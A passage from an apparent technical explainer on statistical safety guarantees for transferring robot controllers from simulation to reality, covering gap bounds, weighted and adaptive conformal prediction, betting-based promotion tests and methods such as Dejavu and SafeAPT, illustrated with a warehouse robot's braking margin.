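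Akella and colleagues draw a new disturbance at each step, so disturbances in opposite directions partly cancel out. But a real robot with one worn wheel pulls to the same side at every step, so its error accumulates. The engineer could simulate a worn wheel on the warehouse robot by keeping the same disturbance throughout a stop.

The measurements came from random positions and commands, which may differ from those the finished controller produces. A new controller can even change the gap between the simulator and the real system, which becomes a problem during the switch to that controller.

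*Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) also describes a way to apply the gap to a whole run instead of a single step. Each run has a robustness value, which is positive if the robot met its objective and larger if it did so by a wider margin. An optimization program searches for the test with the lowest expected robustness in simulation, and a separate search finds the largest expected difference between the simulator and the real robot. Subtracting this difference from the simulated minimum gives a lower bound on the real robot's expected robustness. For example, if the lowest simulated value is 0.30 m of clearance and the largest difference is 0.10 m, the real robot should keep at least 0.20 m on average, even in the hardest test.

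This search looks for the worst case directly instead of relying on random trials to find it. It needs real measurements, and its result is valid only if robustness changes smoothly from one test to the next, within a limit the engineer must specify. The researchers applied the method to a Unitree A1 walking robot and measured a separate gap for each environment. A warehouse engineer could measure separate gaps for dry and wet floors.

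### Bounds that vary with state and action

A single error bound has to be large enough for the worst situation. Suppose the model of the warehouse robot is wrong by 3 cm at 1 m/s and by 12 cm at 2 m/s. With a single bound, the robot has to allow for 12 cm even at 1 m/s.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) replaces the single number with a function γ(x, u) that gives a bound for each state x and action u.

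1. They choose sample states close enough together that every possible state is near one of them.
2. From each sample state, they run a detailed simulator for one time step with every possible action. They repeat this 1,000 times and average the results, because the simulator includes random noise.
3. They compare each average with the prediction of a simple mathematical model, and an optimization program fits a function that lies above all the differences but is as low as possible.
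4. They add an allowance for the states between the samples and for the error in the averages.

The controller's designer then treats γ(x, u) as the largest disturbance that can occur in each situation.

In the first test, a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. An earlier version of the method ignored the simulator's random noise, and 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point ended in a collision. With the new version, none did. In the second test, a pendulum had to stay within limits. The earlier version's controller broke these limits, while the new controller kept the average of 1,000 runs within them. The guarantees were 95.95% for the TurtleBot and 93.8% for the pendulum.

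However, Sangeerth and colleagues did not use a real robot. The function measures the gap between a simple model and a detailed simulator, which they assume is close to reality. They leave measurements on real machines to future work. The guarantees also apply only to the expected, or average, path, which can pass safely between two obstacles even if some runs hit the left one and others hit the right one.

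The tests give little evidence that a varying bound is better than a constant one, because the fitted bounds hardly varied. The TurtleBot's bound on its position error changed by less than 1% in either direction over the range of speeds. The bound was also very conservative, at about 0.11 m for a time step of 0.01 seconds, in which the robot can travel at most 0.01 m. Collecting the data took 8.7 hours for a robot with three state variables. The time needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does in reachability analysis, so a robot with a dozen would need a different way of choosing the sample states.

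### Reweighting simulated scores

Sometimes the simulator models each situation correctly but gets wrong how often each one occurs. Suppose 10% of the simulated stops are made with a heavy load, but in the warehouse 30% are. The engineer can correct this by counting each heavy stop three times and each of the others 0.78 times, then taking the quantile of the weighted scores. This method is called weighted conformal prediction, and the weight is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a situation in reality divided by its probability in simulation.

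To reweight the simulated stops, the engineer can take the share of heavy loads from the warehouse's records, but has to assume that the simulator predicts the right distribution of stopping distances for a given load. If simulated stops with heavy loads are 10 cm too short, a higher weight makes those distances count for more without correcting them.

Reweighting also requires the simulated situations to include all the real ones. If the simulator has no wet floor, no set of weights can produce a wet stop. If it has only a few wet stops and the real floor is often wet, those few scores largely determine the margin, which makes the margin unreliable. Dolgov rejected reweighting for his satellite images because it requires an available likelihood ratio and overlap between the generated and real images.

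Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, describe a version for cases in which nobody knows the likelihood ratio. The engineer chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each score, with higher weights for scores that are likely to resemble the new one. After division by their total, which includes a weight of 1 for the new score, the weights are w₁, w₂ and so on. The coverage is then at least

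1 − α − Σ wᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is the total variation between the joint distribution of all the scores and the same distribution with score i and the new score swapped. If the two are exchangeable, dᵢ is zero.

With this version, the engineer can combine many simulated scores with a few real ones. If the simulated scores have 40% of the total weight and their dᵢ is 0.05, they reduce the guaranteed coverage by 2 percentage points. The real scores don't reduce it if they are exchangeable with the new score. But the engineer still has to know or assume the dᵢ, which replaces the problem of choosing ε with a similar one. Hsu and Tsukamoto offer the weights only as an option. Their main guarantee requires trajectories from the true system, and they tested it on four simulated control problems.

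### Calibrating a simulator's warnings on real outcomes

An engineer can also avoid estimating the gap by using the simulator only to rank situations from dangerous to safe. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to warning systems. The simulator or another model predicts what will happen next, such as how close two cars will come. The system warns if the predicted distance is below a threshold set from real outcomes.

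The engineer collects real situations that ended badly and notes what the simulator had predicted for each. In a new situation, the program gives a warning unless the simulator's prediction looks safer than nearly all of those on record. With M bad outcomes on record, the chance of missing a dangerous situation is at most a rate chosen by the engineer plus 1/(M + 1). Suppose the warehouse has records of 39 overruns and the chosen rate is 2.5%. The robot then gets a warning unless the predicted clearance is greater than the clearance predicted before every one of the 39 overruns, and the chance of a missed warning is at most 2.5% + 1/40 = 5%.

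This 5% is a share of the dangerous situations, whereas the robot's target miss rate is a share of all stops. A poor simulator causes false alarms but doesn't invalidate the guarantee, because any ranking works if the data are exchangeable.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on recorded driving data from Boston and Singapore, with 50 to 70 dangerous situations for calibration. The share of missed warnings stayed within the bound, and false alarms occurred in well under 1% of safe situations. They also tested the method on predicting whether a robot gripper would fail to pick up an object. With the chosen rate at 5%, the system missed 5% of the failures and gave false alarms for 11% of the successful grasps. When they replaced the predictions with random numbers, the share of missed warnings still stayed within the bound, but 90–95% of the successful grasps set off an alarm.

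The gripping data came from synthetic objects, so only the driving tests used real outcomes. In both the gripping and driving tests, Luo and colleagues shuffled the data before dividing them into calibration and test sets, which ensures exchangeability. In a warehouse, worn brakes or a new floor can mean that new data are no longer exchangeable with the calibration data, and the engineer then has to collect new examples.

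The method also needs recorded bad outcomes, which a new robot doesn't have. With fewer than 19, the robot can meet a 5% limit only by giving a warning every time. It can collect overruns safely in front of foam blocks, but those overruns may not resemble the ones in daily work.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) takes a similar approach to controllers that engineers keep updating. Its method, Dejavu, uses data from the real system to test updates trained in simulation. The simulator's quality affects how much real data an update needs to pass the test, but not the safety guarantee.

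## Reducing the margin in steps, each after a statistical test

The warehouse robot starts work with a margin of 0.55 m. Suppose the engineer suspects that 0.30 m would be enough. The robot would then need only 1.30 m of clear floor ahead to drive at its full 2 m/s, instead of 1.55 m. But if the engineer switched straight to 0.30 m and counted the misses, the robot would be operating at a risk nobody had measured yet.

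A promotion test gives the answer while the old margin is still in force.

1. The engineer fixes the candidate, here 0.30 m, and the condition it has to meet, here a miss rate below 5%, shown with 95% confidence.
2. The robot keeps working with the baseline of 0.55 m, and its software logs every stop.
3. A program computes from the log how the candidate would have performed.
4. If the evidence meets the condition, the engineer promotes the candidate, which becomes the new baseline. Otherwise the engineer collects more stops or refuses the candidate.

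A refused candidate may still be safe, because the log may be too short to show it. The test limits only the chance of promoting an unsafe candidate, because that can cause accidents, whereas refusing a safe one keeps the warehouse somewhat slower than it could be.

### When old runs can judge a new margin

The engineer can evaluate a new margin directly from the robot's log, because the margin changes when the robot starts to brake but not how far it then travels. A stop with a score of 0.35 m is within the 0.55 m margin but would have been a miss with a margin of 0.30 m.

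This holds as long as the new margin doesn't change how the robot stops. With 1.5 m of clear floor, the baseline limits the robot to 1.95 m/s, while the candidate allows 2 m/s. Since stopping distance grows with the square of speed, a score of 0.285 m at 1.95 m/s corresponds to 0.30 m at 2 m/s. The engineer can rescale the scores or count only stops from full speed. But if the smaller margin lets the robot enter narrow aisles that it now avoids, the log has no stops from those aisles for testing the new margin.

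If a new controller chooses different actions from the baseline, the engineer can estimate its failure rate before running it on the robot by reweighting the baseline's log. This technique is called importance sampling. Suppose the baseline brakes gently in 80% of approaches and hard in 20%, at random, and the load slips in 2% of gentle stops and 10% of hard ones. The load then slips in 3.6% of all stops. To evaluate a candidate that brakes hard in 40% of approaches, the engineer gives each hard stop in the log a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2 and each gentle stop a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. With these weights, the estimate is that the load would slip in 5.2% of the candidate's stops.

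These weights are exact, unlike the weights for simulated stops, because both controllers are programs and the engineer can read off the probability that each gives to an action. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same fact. The change in how often the controller takes an action is known, even though nobody knows in advance how the world will respond to it.

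However, as with simulated stops, reweighting can't supply missing cases, so the baseline must choose at random, with some chance of taking each action the candidate might take. The weights also multiply over a run. If the candidate is twice as likely as the baseline to take each of ten successive actions, that run gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and can outweigh all the others.

### Why repeated checks inflate the error

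Under the 59-trial calculation, the 0.30 m margin passes its promotion test if 59 stops contain no miss. After one miss, the engineer may be tempted to continue to 93 stops, where the same kind of calculation allows one miss, then to 124, where it allows two, and then to 153, where it allows three.

Each of these tests, run alone, has at most a 5% chance of passing a margin that should fail. Repeating the tests raises that chance. For a margin with a true miss rate of exactly 5%, which should fail, the probability of having passed at least once is 7.5% after the second test, 9.3% after the third and 10.6% after the fourth. It approaches 100% as the number of tests grows without limit.

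The engineer could avoid the problem by choosing the number of stops in advance and checking only once, but that requires a good guess. With too few stops, a safe candidate is likely to fail the test, and with too many, the robot keeps an unnecessarily large margin for weeks.

### Testing by betting

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) describes tests that remain valid however often someone checks the results. Each test consists of repeated bets against a claim. If the bets win a lot of money, the claim is probably false.

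The claim to disprove is that the 0.30 m margin misses in at least 5% of stops. The program starts with a capital of 1 and chooses a bet λ before each stop. After the stop, it multiplies the capital by

1 + λ(0.05 − Y),

where Y is 1 for a miss and 0 for a clean stop. With λ = 0.5, a clean stop multiplies the capital by 1.025 and a miss multiplies it by 0.525.

If the miss rate is exactly 5%, the game is fair, because 0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1. If the miss rate is higher, the capital shrinks on average. By Ville's inequality, capital that starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds for any number of checks, so the engineer can look at the capital after each stop and promote the candidate as soon as the capital reaches 20, with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%.

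With λ = 0.5, this takes 122 clean stops if there is no miss. With one miss it takes 148 clean stops, so each miss costs about 26 more. Other bets give different results:

| Bet λ | Clean stops needed with no miss | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 302 | 323 | 344 |
| 0.5 | 122 | 148 | 174 |
| 1.0 | 62 | 123 | 185 |
| 1.053 (the maximum) | 59 | never | never |

The maximum bet stakes all the capital on every stop. It reproduces the 59-trial calculation, but a single miss reduces the capital to zero. Smaller bets require more clean stops but allow for more misses.

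The best fixed bet is (0.05 − p)/0.0475, where p is the true miss rate. A bet of 0.5 suits a miss rate of about 2.6%. With that bet, the capital reaches 20 after about 265 stops on average if the true rate is 2%. If the true rate is 4%, the margin still meets the target, but a bet of 0.5 is too large and the capital tends to shrink. Confirming a margin this close to the target takes about 2,700 stops, even with the best bet of about 0.21.

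The engineer doesn't know p, but the program may change the bet before each stop, using only the results of earlier stops. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas give rules for setting the bet from the average and spread of the results so far. Their method also produces an upper bound on the miss rate. The program runs a separate game for every possible miss rate, not just 5%, and the bound is the highest rate for which the capital is still below 20. The series of these bounds is called a betting confidence sequence.

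The chance of a miss, given everything logged so far, has to stay the same from stop to stop, though the stops don't have to be independent. If the margin misses in 1% of stops on dry days and 15% on wet days, 122 stops without a miss during a dry fortnight can lead to a wrong promotion.

An engineer can also test several margins on the same stops, say 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 m. Every miss with a margin of 0.40 m would also be a miss with 0.30 m, so if the bets are the same, the capital for 0.30 m is never higher than the capital for 0.40 m. An unsafe margin can therefore pass only if the largest unsafe margin tested also passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. This lets the engineer switch to each margin as it passes, without making the test stricter to allow for the number of margins.

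### How Dejavu tests a new controller

Controllers that choose different actions have no such order, so each new test adds another chance of wrongly promoting one. Dejavu, a method by Tangri and Calliess, combines importance sampling with a betting confidence sequence to limit the total chance of error over any number of updates.

It measures safety by a cost that the system incurs at each time step. The cost is between zero and a known maximum. For example, a robot might incur a cost of 1 whenever it is in a forbidden area. The program multiplies each cost by a discount factor (0.99 in the experiments) once for every step that has passed, so later costs count less. A controller is safe if its expected total cost per run, after discounting, is at most a limit ℓ.

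One test proceeds as follows.

1. A training program produces a candidate in simulation, starting from the baseline. In the paper's version, a penalty keeps the candidate's actions close to the baseline's. The program then freezes the candidate.
2. The baseline runs on the real system. For each step t of each run, the program computes ρₜ, the candidate's probability of the action taken divided by the baseline's. It multiplies these ratios from the start of the run up to step t and caps the product at a fixed maximum.
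3. It multiplies each step's discounted cost by the capped product and adds up the results. If the cap never takes effect, the average of these sums over many runs is the candidate's expected cost up to the end of the recording.
4. A betting confidence sequence gives an upper bound Uₙ on that average after n runs. The program promotes the candidate if Uₙ + c ≤ ℓ, where c is the largest cost that could still arise after the recording ends.

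If the condition fails, the baseline makes another batch of runs and the program checks again. The program rejects the candidate when all the data allotted to the test has been used, or earlier if the remaining runs are unlikely to be enough to meet the condition.

The number of runs depends mostly on the slack, which is how far the candidate's expected cost lies below the limit. On average, a test at error level a needs at least

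2 ln(1/a) × (R − ℓ)/s

runs, where s is the slack and R is the largest value the weighted sum can take (c is small enough to ignore here). In one of the benchmarks, ℓ is 5 and R is about 272. A candidate with no cost at all would need about 424 runs of 1,000 steps to pass the first test, and one with an expected cost of 2.5 would need about 850. When costs vary a lot from run to run, the number grows with 1/s² instead. An optimistic simulator makes the problem worse, because its candidates have less slack in reality than in simulation. The engineer can compensate by training them to a stricter limit.

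### An error budget for unlimited updates

If every test had a 1% chance of a wrong promotion, the bound on the total error would reach 100% after a hundred tests. Dejavu instead starts with a fixed lifetime budget and releases a share of

1/((k+1)(k+2))

at stage k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, and they add up to 1. With the 7.5% budget from the experiments, the first shares are 3.75%, 1.25% and about 0.6%.

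On their own, the later shares would soon be so small that a test would need enormous amounts of data. To save data, Dejavu reuses the recorded runs after a refusal to test the next candidate. After a promotion, it passes the successful test's error level on to the next test. This is valid because promoting a safe candidate uses none of the test's allowance for a wrong promotion, and if the candidate is unsafe, the lifetime guarantee has already failed and later tests can't make it fail again.

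Dejavu releases one share of its error budget per baseline instead of one per test, so that data can be reused. Part of the share goes to the first candidate tested against that baseline, and the rest is reserved for later candidates. Dejavu fixes these error levels before it records the baseline's first run. In an unbroken series of promotions, the error level settles at about 65% of the lifetime budget instead of falling to zero.

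Tangri and Calliess prove that the probability of ever deploying an unsafe controller is at most the lifetime budget plus the probability that the initial controller was unsafe. In their experiments these were 7.5% and 2.5%, or 10% in total. The proof makes five assumptions:

- Every cost lies between zero and a known maximum.
- The product of the ratios never exceeds the cap.
- Nobody trains or chooses a candidate with real data or test results from the current baseline.
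- The initial controller is safe, or has passed a test of its own.
- The runs are independent, start from the same distribution of states and take place in a system that doesn't change.

### What the benchmarks found

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks. In each task, they used a second simulator as the "real" system and deliberately made the training simulator too optimistic.

| Task | What incurs a cost | How the "real" system differs | "Real" steps used, on average |
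|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity: run as fast as possible | Exceeding 3.21 m/s | Actuators 10–30% stronger, slightly less mass and damping | 9.57 of 10 million |
| PointGoal: drive to a target | Entering one of 16 hazard regions | Actuators 10–30% stronger, 10–35% less damping, one-step delay | 8.65 of 10 million |
| IcyLake: cross a 4 × 4 grid | Stepping on an icy tile | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% | 0.80 of 1 million |

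They repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds and compared Dejavu with three other methods. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) trains directly on the real system and limits only how much each update can violate the constraint. SPiDR penalizes states where simulators' predictions differ, and it deployed every retrained controller without a test. High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), a method from 2015, also tests each candidate on the baseline's data, but it fixes the amount of data in advance and uses a more conservative bound.

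Dejavu met its lifetime guarantee on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods, SPiDR and HCPI. CPO earned the most reward, but it frequently deployed controllers that exceeded the cost limit. HCPI was safe but hardly improved on the initial controller, and its guarantee covers only one test at a time. On the two larger tasks it had enough data for about 30 tests, each with a permitted error of 7.5%, so the permitted errors could add up to more than 100%.

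The comparison with SPiDR is less clear-cut than it appears from the results. SPiDR used no real data for training, while Dejavu used most of its real-data budget. But the researchers had to tune SPiDR's penalty for each task by trying several values in the "real" environment, and they didn't count those trials as data. Dejavu used the same penalty and cap throughout.

The benchmarks also did not fully satisfy the assumption about the cap. When the cap takes effect, it lowers the measured cost, which can make an unsafe candidate look safe. The researchers checked for this using the average capped product, which is 1 if the cap never takes effect. It was 0.98 on IcyLake, 0.92 on PointGoal and only 0.80 on HalfCheetahVelocity. If the shortfall of 0.20 were the same at every step, the true expected cost could be up to 20 higher than the test measured, compared with a limit of 5. Separate cost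 measurements showed that the deployed controllers stayed safe, but on this task the theorem alone does not explain why.

### Where Dejavu falls short for a real machine

Dejavu limits the expected cost, not the cost of each run. If the robot's expected overrun is 1 cm, it may overrun by 1 cm every time or by 1 m once in a hundred stops. An engineer can limit the probability of a miss by defining the cost as 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, but the guarantee still applies to the average over runs.

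The method also needs a safe controller to start with. For the warehouse robot, the enlarged simulation margin can provide one, and the engineer can confirm that it is safe with a betting test on the stops it makes. Independence is harder to achieve because the robot doesn't return to a random starting point after each delivery, its brakes wear, and the floor changes with the weather. Tangri and Calliess leave systems without resets and systems that change over time to future work.

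They say the main limitation is the amount of data required. If a controller acts every 0.1 s, ten million steps take more than eleven days of continuous driving. A fleet of robots could collect that quickly, but a single machine with expensive runs could not. When only the margin changes, the direct test on logged scores needs much less data, since it uses no weights and can pass after 122 stops.

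### Adopting only part of a new controller

Dejavu accepts or refuses a candidate as a whole, whereas Conformal Policy Control uses the safe controller's data to set how far to move towards the new one. An engineer who estimated the risk of many intermediate controllers and chose the least cautious one that looked safe would be more likely to pick one whose estimated risk was too low by chance.

Prinster and colleagues cap the ratio between the new controller's probability of an action and the safe controller's. Where the new probability is higher than the cap times the safe one, they reduce it to that value, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. A very low cap reproduces the safe controller, and a very high one leaves the new controller unchanged.

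Suppose the new controller brakes hard in 80% of approaches and the safe one in 20%. With a cap of 1, the combined controller brakes hard in 50% of approaches. At the slip rates used above, 2% for gentle stops and 10% for hard ones, the load would then slip in 6% of stops. With a cap of 0.5, the combined controller brakes hard in a third of approaches, and the load would slip in 4.7% of stops. A cap of 0.6 gives a slip rate of exactly 5%.

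The program doesn't know the slip rates, so it estimates the risk from weighted data. It adds a precaution by assuming that the next action has the largest possible weight and the worst possible outcome. It starts with a low cap, raises it step by step and stops before the estimated risk first exceeds the target α. The expected loss is then at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if one data point were different. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 6.9%. The guarantee is an average over situations and over possible data sets, so a particular data set can give a higher risk. It also requires exact weights, which take too long to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

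The experiments applied the policy method to choosing training data for regression models and to designing sequences in a synthetic problem that resembles protein engineering. Without the method's control, more than 80% of the proposed sequences became infeasible. The method kept the infeasible share near the chosen level, and moderate limits led to slightly better sequences because fewer attempts were wasted. None of the experiments controlled a physical machine, where an unsafe action can affect everything that follows.

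### Trying candidates on the real robot

Testing every candidate on old data is slow, and it fails if the baseline never behaves like the candidate. In *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022), the robot tries new controllers itself, in a carefully chosen order.

Their program first builds a large collection of controllers in simulation, each for a different outcome, such as where a hockey puck comes to rest. It runs the controllers under several simulated conditions and records each one's worst safety score. For each outcome, it keeps the controller whose worst score is best.

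Two Gaussian processes predict each controller's safety and reward on the real robot, starting from the simulated values. The program considers only controllers whose predicted safety, minus κ times the uncertainty, is above the limit. It tries the one with the largest expected improvement in reward, then updates both predictions with the result. This is a form of safe Bayesian optimization. With κ = 1.64, the chance of a violation is at most 5% per trial, provided the Gaussian process describes the real robot's safety correctly.

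A simulated asteroid lander illustrates the procedure. It had to hover at 100 m without dropping below 40 m, and the program didn't know the strength of gravity. The lander first hovered at about 200 m, because the safety of lower altitudes was too uncertain, then descended to 100 m over several trials.

Kaushik and colleagues also had a real Kuka robot arm hit a puck towards a target 10 cm from a safety boundary. In eight experiments of 15 shots each, the puck never crossed the boundary. There were an average of 4.4 violations per experiment when the program used the simulated safety scores without correcting them with real data, and 3.0 when it corrected them but had built its collection under only one simulated condition. Varying the simulation and using real data therefore both improved safety.

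SafeAPT needed only a few minutes of real shots, far less than Dejavu's millions of steps, but its guarantee is weaker. If the Gaussian process is wrong, the 5% bound is invalid, and a real violation reveals the error. In simulation, over 15 experiments of 20 trials per task, SafeAPT still averaged 0.33 violations per experiment with a jointed arm and 0.07 with the puck. Such violations are acceptable for a puck on a table, but the warehouse robot's trials would have to take place in front of foam blocks.

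*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) reduces the risk of such trials with a fallback controller. The robot uses a camera to navigate through rooms. Between basic simulation and reality, the method adds a training stage called Lab, which is more realistic than the simulation and puts more weight on safety. One controller steers towards the goal, while the fallback steers away from obstacles. A safety critic, a function learned with a version of reachability analysis, estimates how close the robot is to danger. When this estimate crosses a threshold, the fallback takes over.

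After the Lab stage, Hsu and colleagues computed lower bounds on the controllers' success rates in new environments. The bounds were 70–90%, allowing failure rates of 10–30%, far above the warehouse robot's 5% target. The researchers also ran their robot three times in each of ten real indoor spaces. Even if all 30 runs had succeeded, the true failure rate could have been as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence.

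## Adjusting the margin after every observation

A promotion test leaves the baseline margin unchanged until there is enough evidence for a smaller one. Adaptive conformal inference instead changes the margin slightly after every stop. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the method for data whose distribution changes over time in unknown ways, so it doesn't require the data to be exchangeable.

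### The update rule

In the original version, a program stores past scores and adjusts which quantile of them serves as the margin. After a miss it takes a higher quantile, and after a clean stop a slightly lower one. A simpler version adjusts the margin directly. If q(t) is the margin at stop t, the next margin is

q(t+1) = q(t) + η(miss − α),

where "miss" is 1 for a miss and 0 for a clean stop, and η is the step size in metres. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this quantile tracking.

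With η = 0.02 m and α = 5%, a clean stop lowers the robot's margin by 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 m, or 1 mm. A miss raises it by 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 m, or 19 mm. The changes balance at one miss for every 19 clean stops, which is a miss rate of 5%. Going from the initial margin of 0.55 m to 0.30 m takes 250 clean stops. With a target miss rate of 0.1% instead of 5%, each clean stop would lower the margin by only 0.02 mm, and the same reduction would take 12,500.

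The 250 clean stops don't show that 0.30 m is enough, because the rule compares each score only with the margin in force at that stop, whereas a promotion test compares every score with 0.30 m.

### What a cautious start is worth

Over T stops, each miss adds η to the margin and every stop, clean or not, subtracts ηα. The total change is therefore η times the number of misses, minus ηαT. Dividing by η gives

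total misses − αT = (q(T+1) − q(1))/η.

The left side is how far the number of misses is above or below the target, αT. The right side depends only on where the margin starts and ends, because the values in between cancel out. Gibbs and Candès use the same cancellation to prove their main bound. The cancellation is arithmetic, so it needs no assumption about the floor or the brakes.

Suppose the robot's margin ends at 0.30 m. If it started at 0.55 m, the right side is −0.25/0.02 = −12.5, so the robot has had 12.5 fewer misses than the target number. If it started at zero, the right side is 0.30/0.02 = 15, so the robot has had 15 more misses than the target number. Over 1,000 stops, the target number is 50, so the robot misses 37 or 38 times if it starts from the enlarged simulation margin of 0.55 m and 65 times if it starts from zero. Starting from the enlarged margin therefore avoids 27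 or 28 misses, but the margin is larger than necessary for a few hundred stops.

Gibbs and Candès reach a similar conclusion in a simplified model with one fixed ideal value, where the average error in the miss rate is proportional to the starting value's distance from the ideal. They argue that improving on their general bound requires an assumption about how good the starting value is. For the robot, the simulated stops and the allowance for the simulator's errors are the basis for such an assumption.

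The starting value matters less in forecasting, where an early miss usually does no physical damage. In *AdaptiveConformal*, Susmann, Chambaz and Josse (2023) describe a software package that they tested on influenza forecasts. They note that any starting value is acceptable in theory because its effect fades, and their package starts at zero by default when the rule adjusts the width of the forecast interval directly. An engineer who used that default for the robot would accept the 15 extra misses.

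### The long-run bound and its weakness

The identity limits the miss rate as long as the margin stays within fixed bounds. If the robot always decelerates at 1 m/s² or more, it needs at most 2 m to stop from 2 m/s, so no score exceeds 1.0 m. A margin above 1.0 m therefore can't produce a miss, so the rule lowers it. If the program also records negative scores as zero, any margin below zero produces a miss, and the rule raises it. The margin therefore stays between −0.001 m and 1.019 m.

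Starting from 0.55 m, the robot can exceed the target number by at most (1.019 − 0.55)/0.02, or about 23 misses. Starting from zero, the limit is about 51. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, give the general form for a constant step. If all scores lie between 0 and B, and the margin starts in that range, the observed miss rate after T stops differs from α by at most

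(B + η)/(ηT).

For the robot, this bound is 51/T, or 5.1 percentage points after 1,000 stops and 0.5 after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of scores, even if a smaller margin changes how the robot drives and therefore the scores.

However, the bound limits only the average miss rate, so many misses can still occur in a row. Suppose the floor stays dry for months and the robot never stops more than 0.10 m beyond the predicted distance. The rule keeps lowering the margin until misses occur, so the margin settles near or below 0.10 m. If rain then wets the floor and every stop needs a margin of 0.40 m, the robot overruns its margin about 16 times in a row before the margin is large enough. Those misses barely change the average over several thousand stops.

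Susmann and colleagues give an extreme example of intervals that have the correct average coverage but are individually uninformative. A program can cover exactly half of all observations by alternating between an interval of zero width and an infinitely wide one.

On real data, the method can do much better than the bound requires. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the daily volatility of share prices, with a target coverage of 90%. They measured coverage in windows of 500 trading days, which can hide a week of poor coverage. On the four shares they show, coverage in these windows stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. A method with a fixed target quantile did much worse, and failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The researchers chose these four shares because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive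 method performed well on all 12 shares they examined.

An engineer can prevent the slow decline during quiet periods by setting a floor, a lowest permitted margin. With a floor, each change in the margin is at least η(miss − α). Adding up these changes shows that the number of misses in excess of the target is at most the total change in the margin divided by η. The upper limit on misses therefore still holds, though the miss rate may end up below 5%. A natural floor is the smallest margin that has passed a promotion test.

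### Constant and decaying steps

The step size determines how quickly the margin reacts and how much it fluctuates when nothing has changed. The table compares three constant steps for the robot. The last column assumes that when the margin is near 0.30 m, each extra centimetre lowers the miss rate by half a percentage point.

| Step η | Clean stops from 0.55 to 0.30 m | Extra misses if the margin starts at zero and ends at 0.30 m | Misses in a row to add 0.10 m | Typical fluctuation around 0.30 m |
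|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 m | 1,000 | 60 | 22 | 1.5 cm |
| 0.02 m | 250 | 15 | 6 | 3 cm |
| 0.08 m | 63 | about 4 | 2 | 6 cm |

At the middle setting, a 3 cm fluctuation moves the miss rate about 1.5 percentage points above or below the target. The fluctuation grows with the square root of the step, so quadrupling the step doubles it.

If the step is constant, the margin never settles. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that even if conditions never change, the coverage of the current margin falls to 0% and rises to 100% infinitely often. With a small step, the robot would have to run for an extremely long time before coverage reached these extremes, but smaller swings continue throughout.

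The alternative is to shrink the step over time, for example in proportion to t^(−0.6). If the scores are independent and come from the same distribution, the margin then converges to the correct value. For any sequence of scores, the bound on the miss rate still shrinks to zero, although more slowly than with a constant step.

A decaying step changes the robot's margin too slowly in both directions. If the step starts at 0.02 m and shrinks in this way, reducing the margin from 0.55 to 0.30 m takes about 100,000 clean stops. After 1,000 stops, a miss raises the margin by only 0.3 mm, so adding 0.10 m for a wet floor would take more than 330 misses, compared with six for a constant step.

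A practical compromise is to keep the step constant until the margin has come down, then shrink the step, and enlarge it again when conditions seem to have changed. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a bound for any sequence of steps, which implies that the long-run miss rate still approaches the target if resets are rare and the step doesn't shrink too quickly between them. But somebody has to notice the change before resetting the step.

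### The cost of enforcing the long-run rate

*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) examines how much of the fluctuation is unavoidable. If the engineer knew the exact margin that produces a miss in 5% of stops and never changed it, a million stops would produce 50,000 misses on average, with a standard deviation of about 218 from chance alone. The constant-step rule keeps the total within about 51 of the target number, however many stops the robot makes. It does this by enlarging a correct margin after bad luck and reducing it after good luck.

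Gui and colleagues express the limit on how far the number of misses can be above or below target as κT^(1−β), where κ is a constant and a larger β makes the limit stricter. With β = 1, the limit does not grow with T, as with the constant step. They measure how far the algorithm falls short of a perfectly calibrated margin under stable conditions by counting the occasions when one misses and the other does not.

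When β is at most 1/2, the best possible algorithm differs from the ideal margin on a number of occasions that grows like √T. The number would grow just as fast without any limit, because any algorithm has to learn the right margin from data. When β is above 1/2, the number grows at least like T^β, even if the algorithm is given the distribution of the scores.

Adaptive conformal inference with decaying steps doesn't reach the best rate, √T. Under the paper's conditions, its disagreements over T stops grow like T^((1+β)/2). With β = 1/2 and 10,000 stops, that expression is 1,000, while √T is 100, although unknown constants multiply both.

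The algorithm that reaches the best rate uses the ordinary conformal quantile of all past scores and overrides it only when the next result could break the limit. If a miss would take the total too high, the algorithm uses an infinite margin, which means the robot stands still or hands over to the fallback controller. If a clean stop would take the total too low, the algorithm forces a miss, which makes no sense for a robot.

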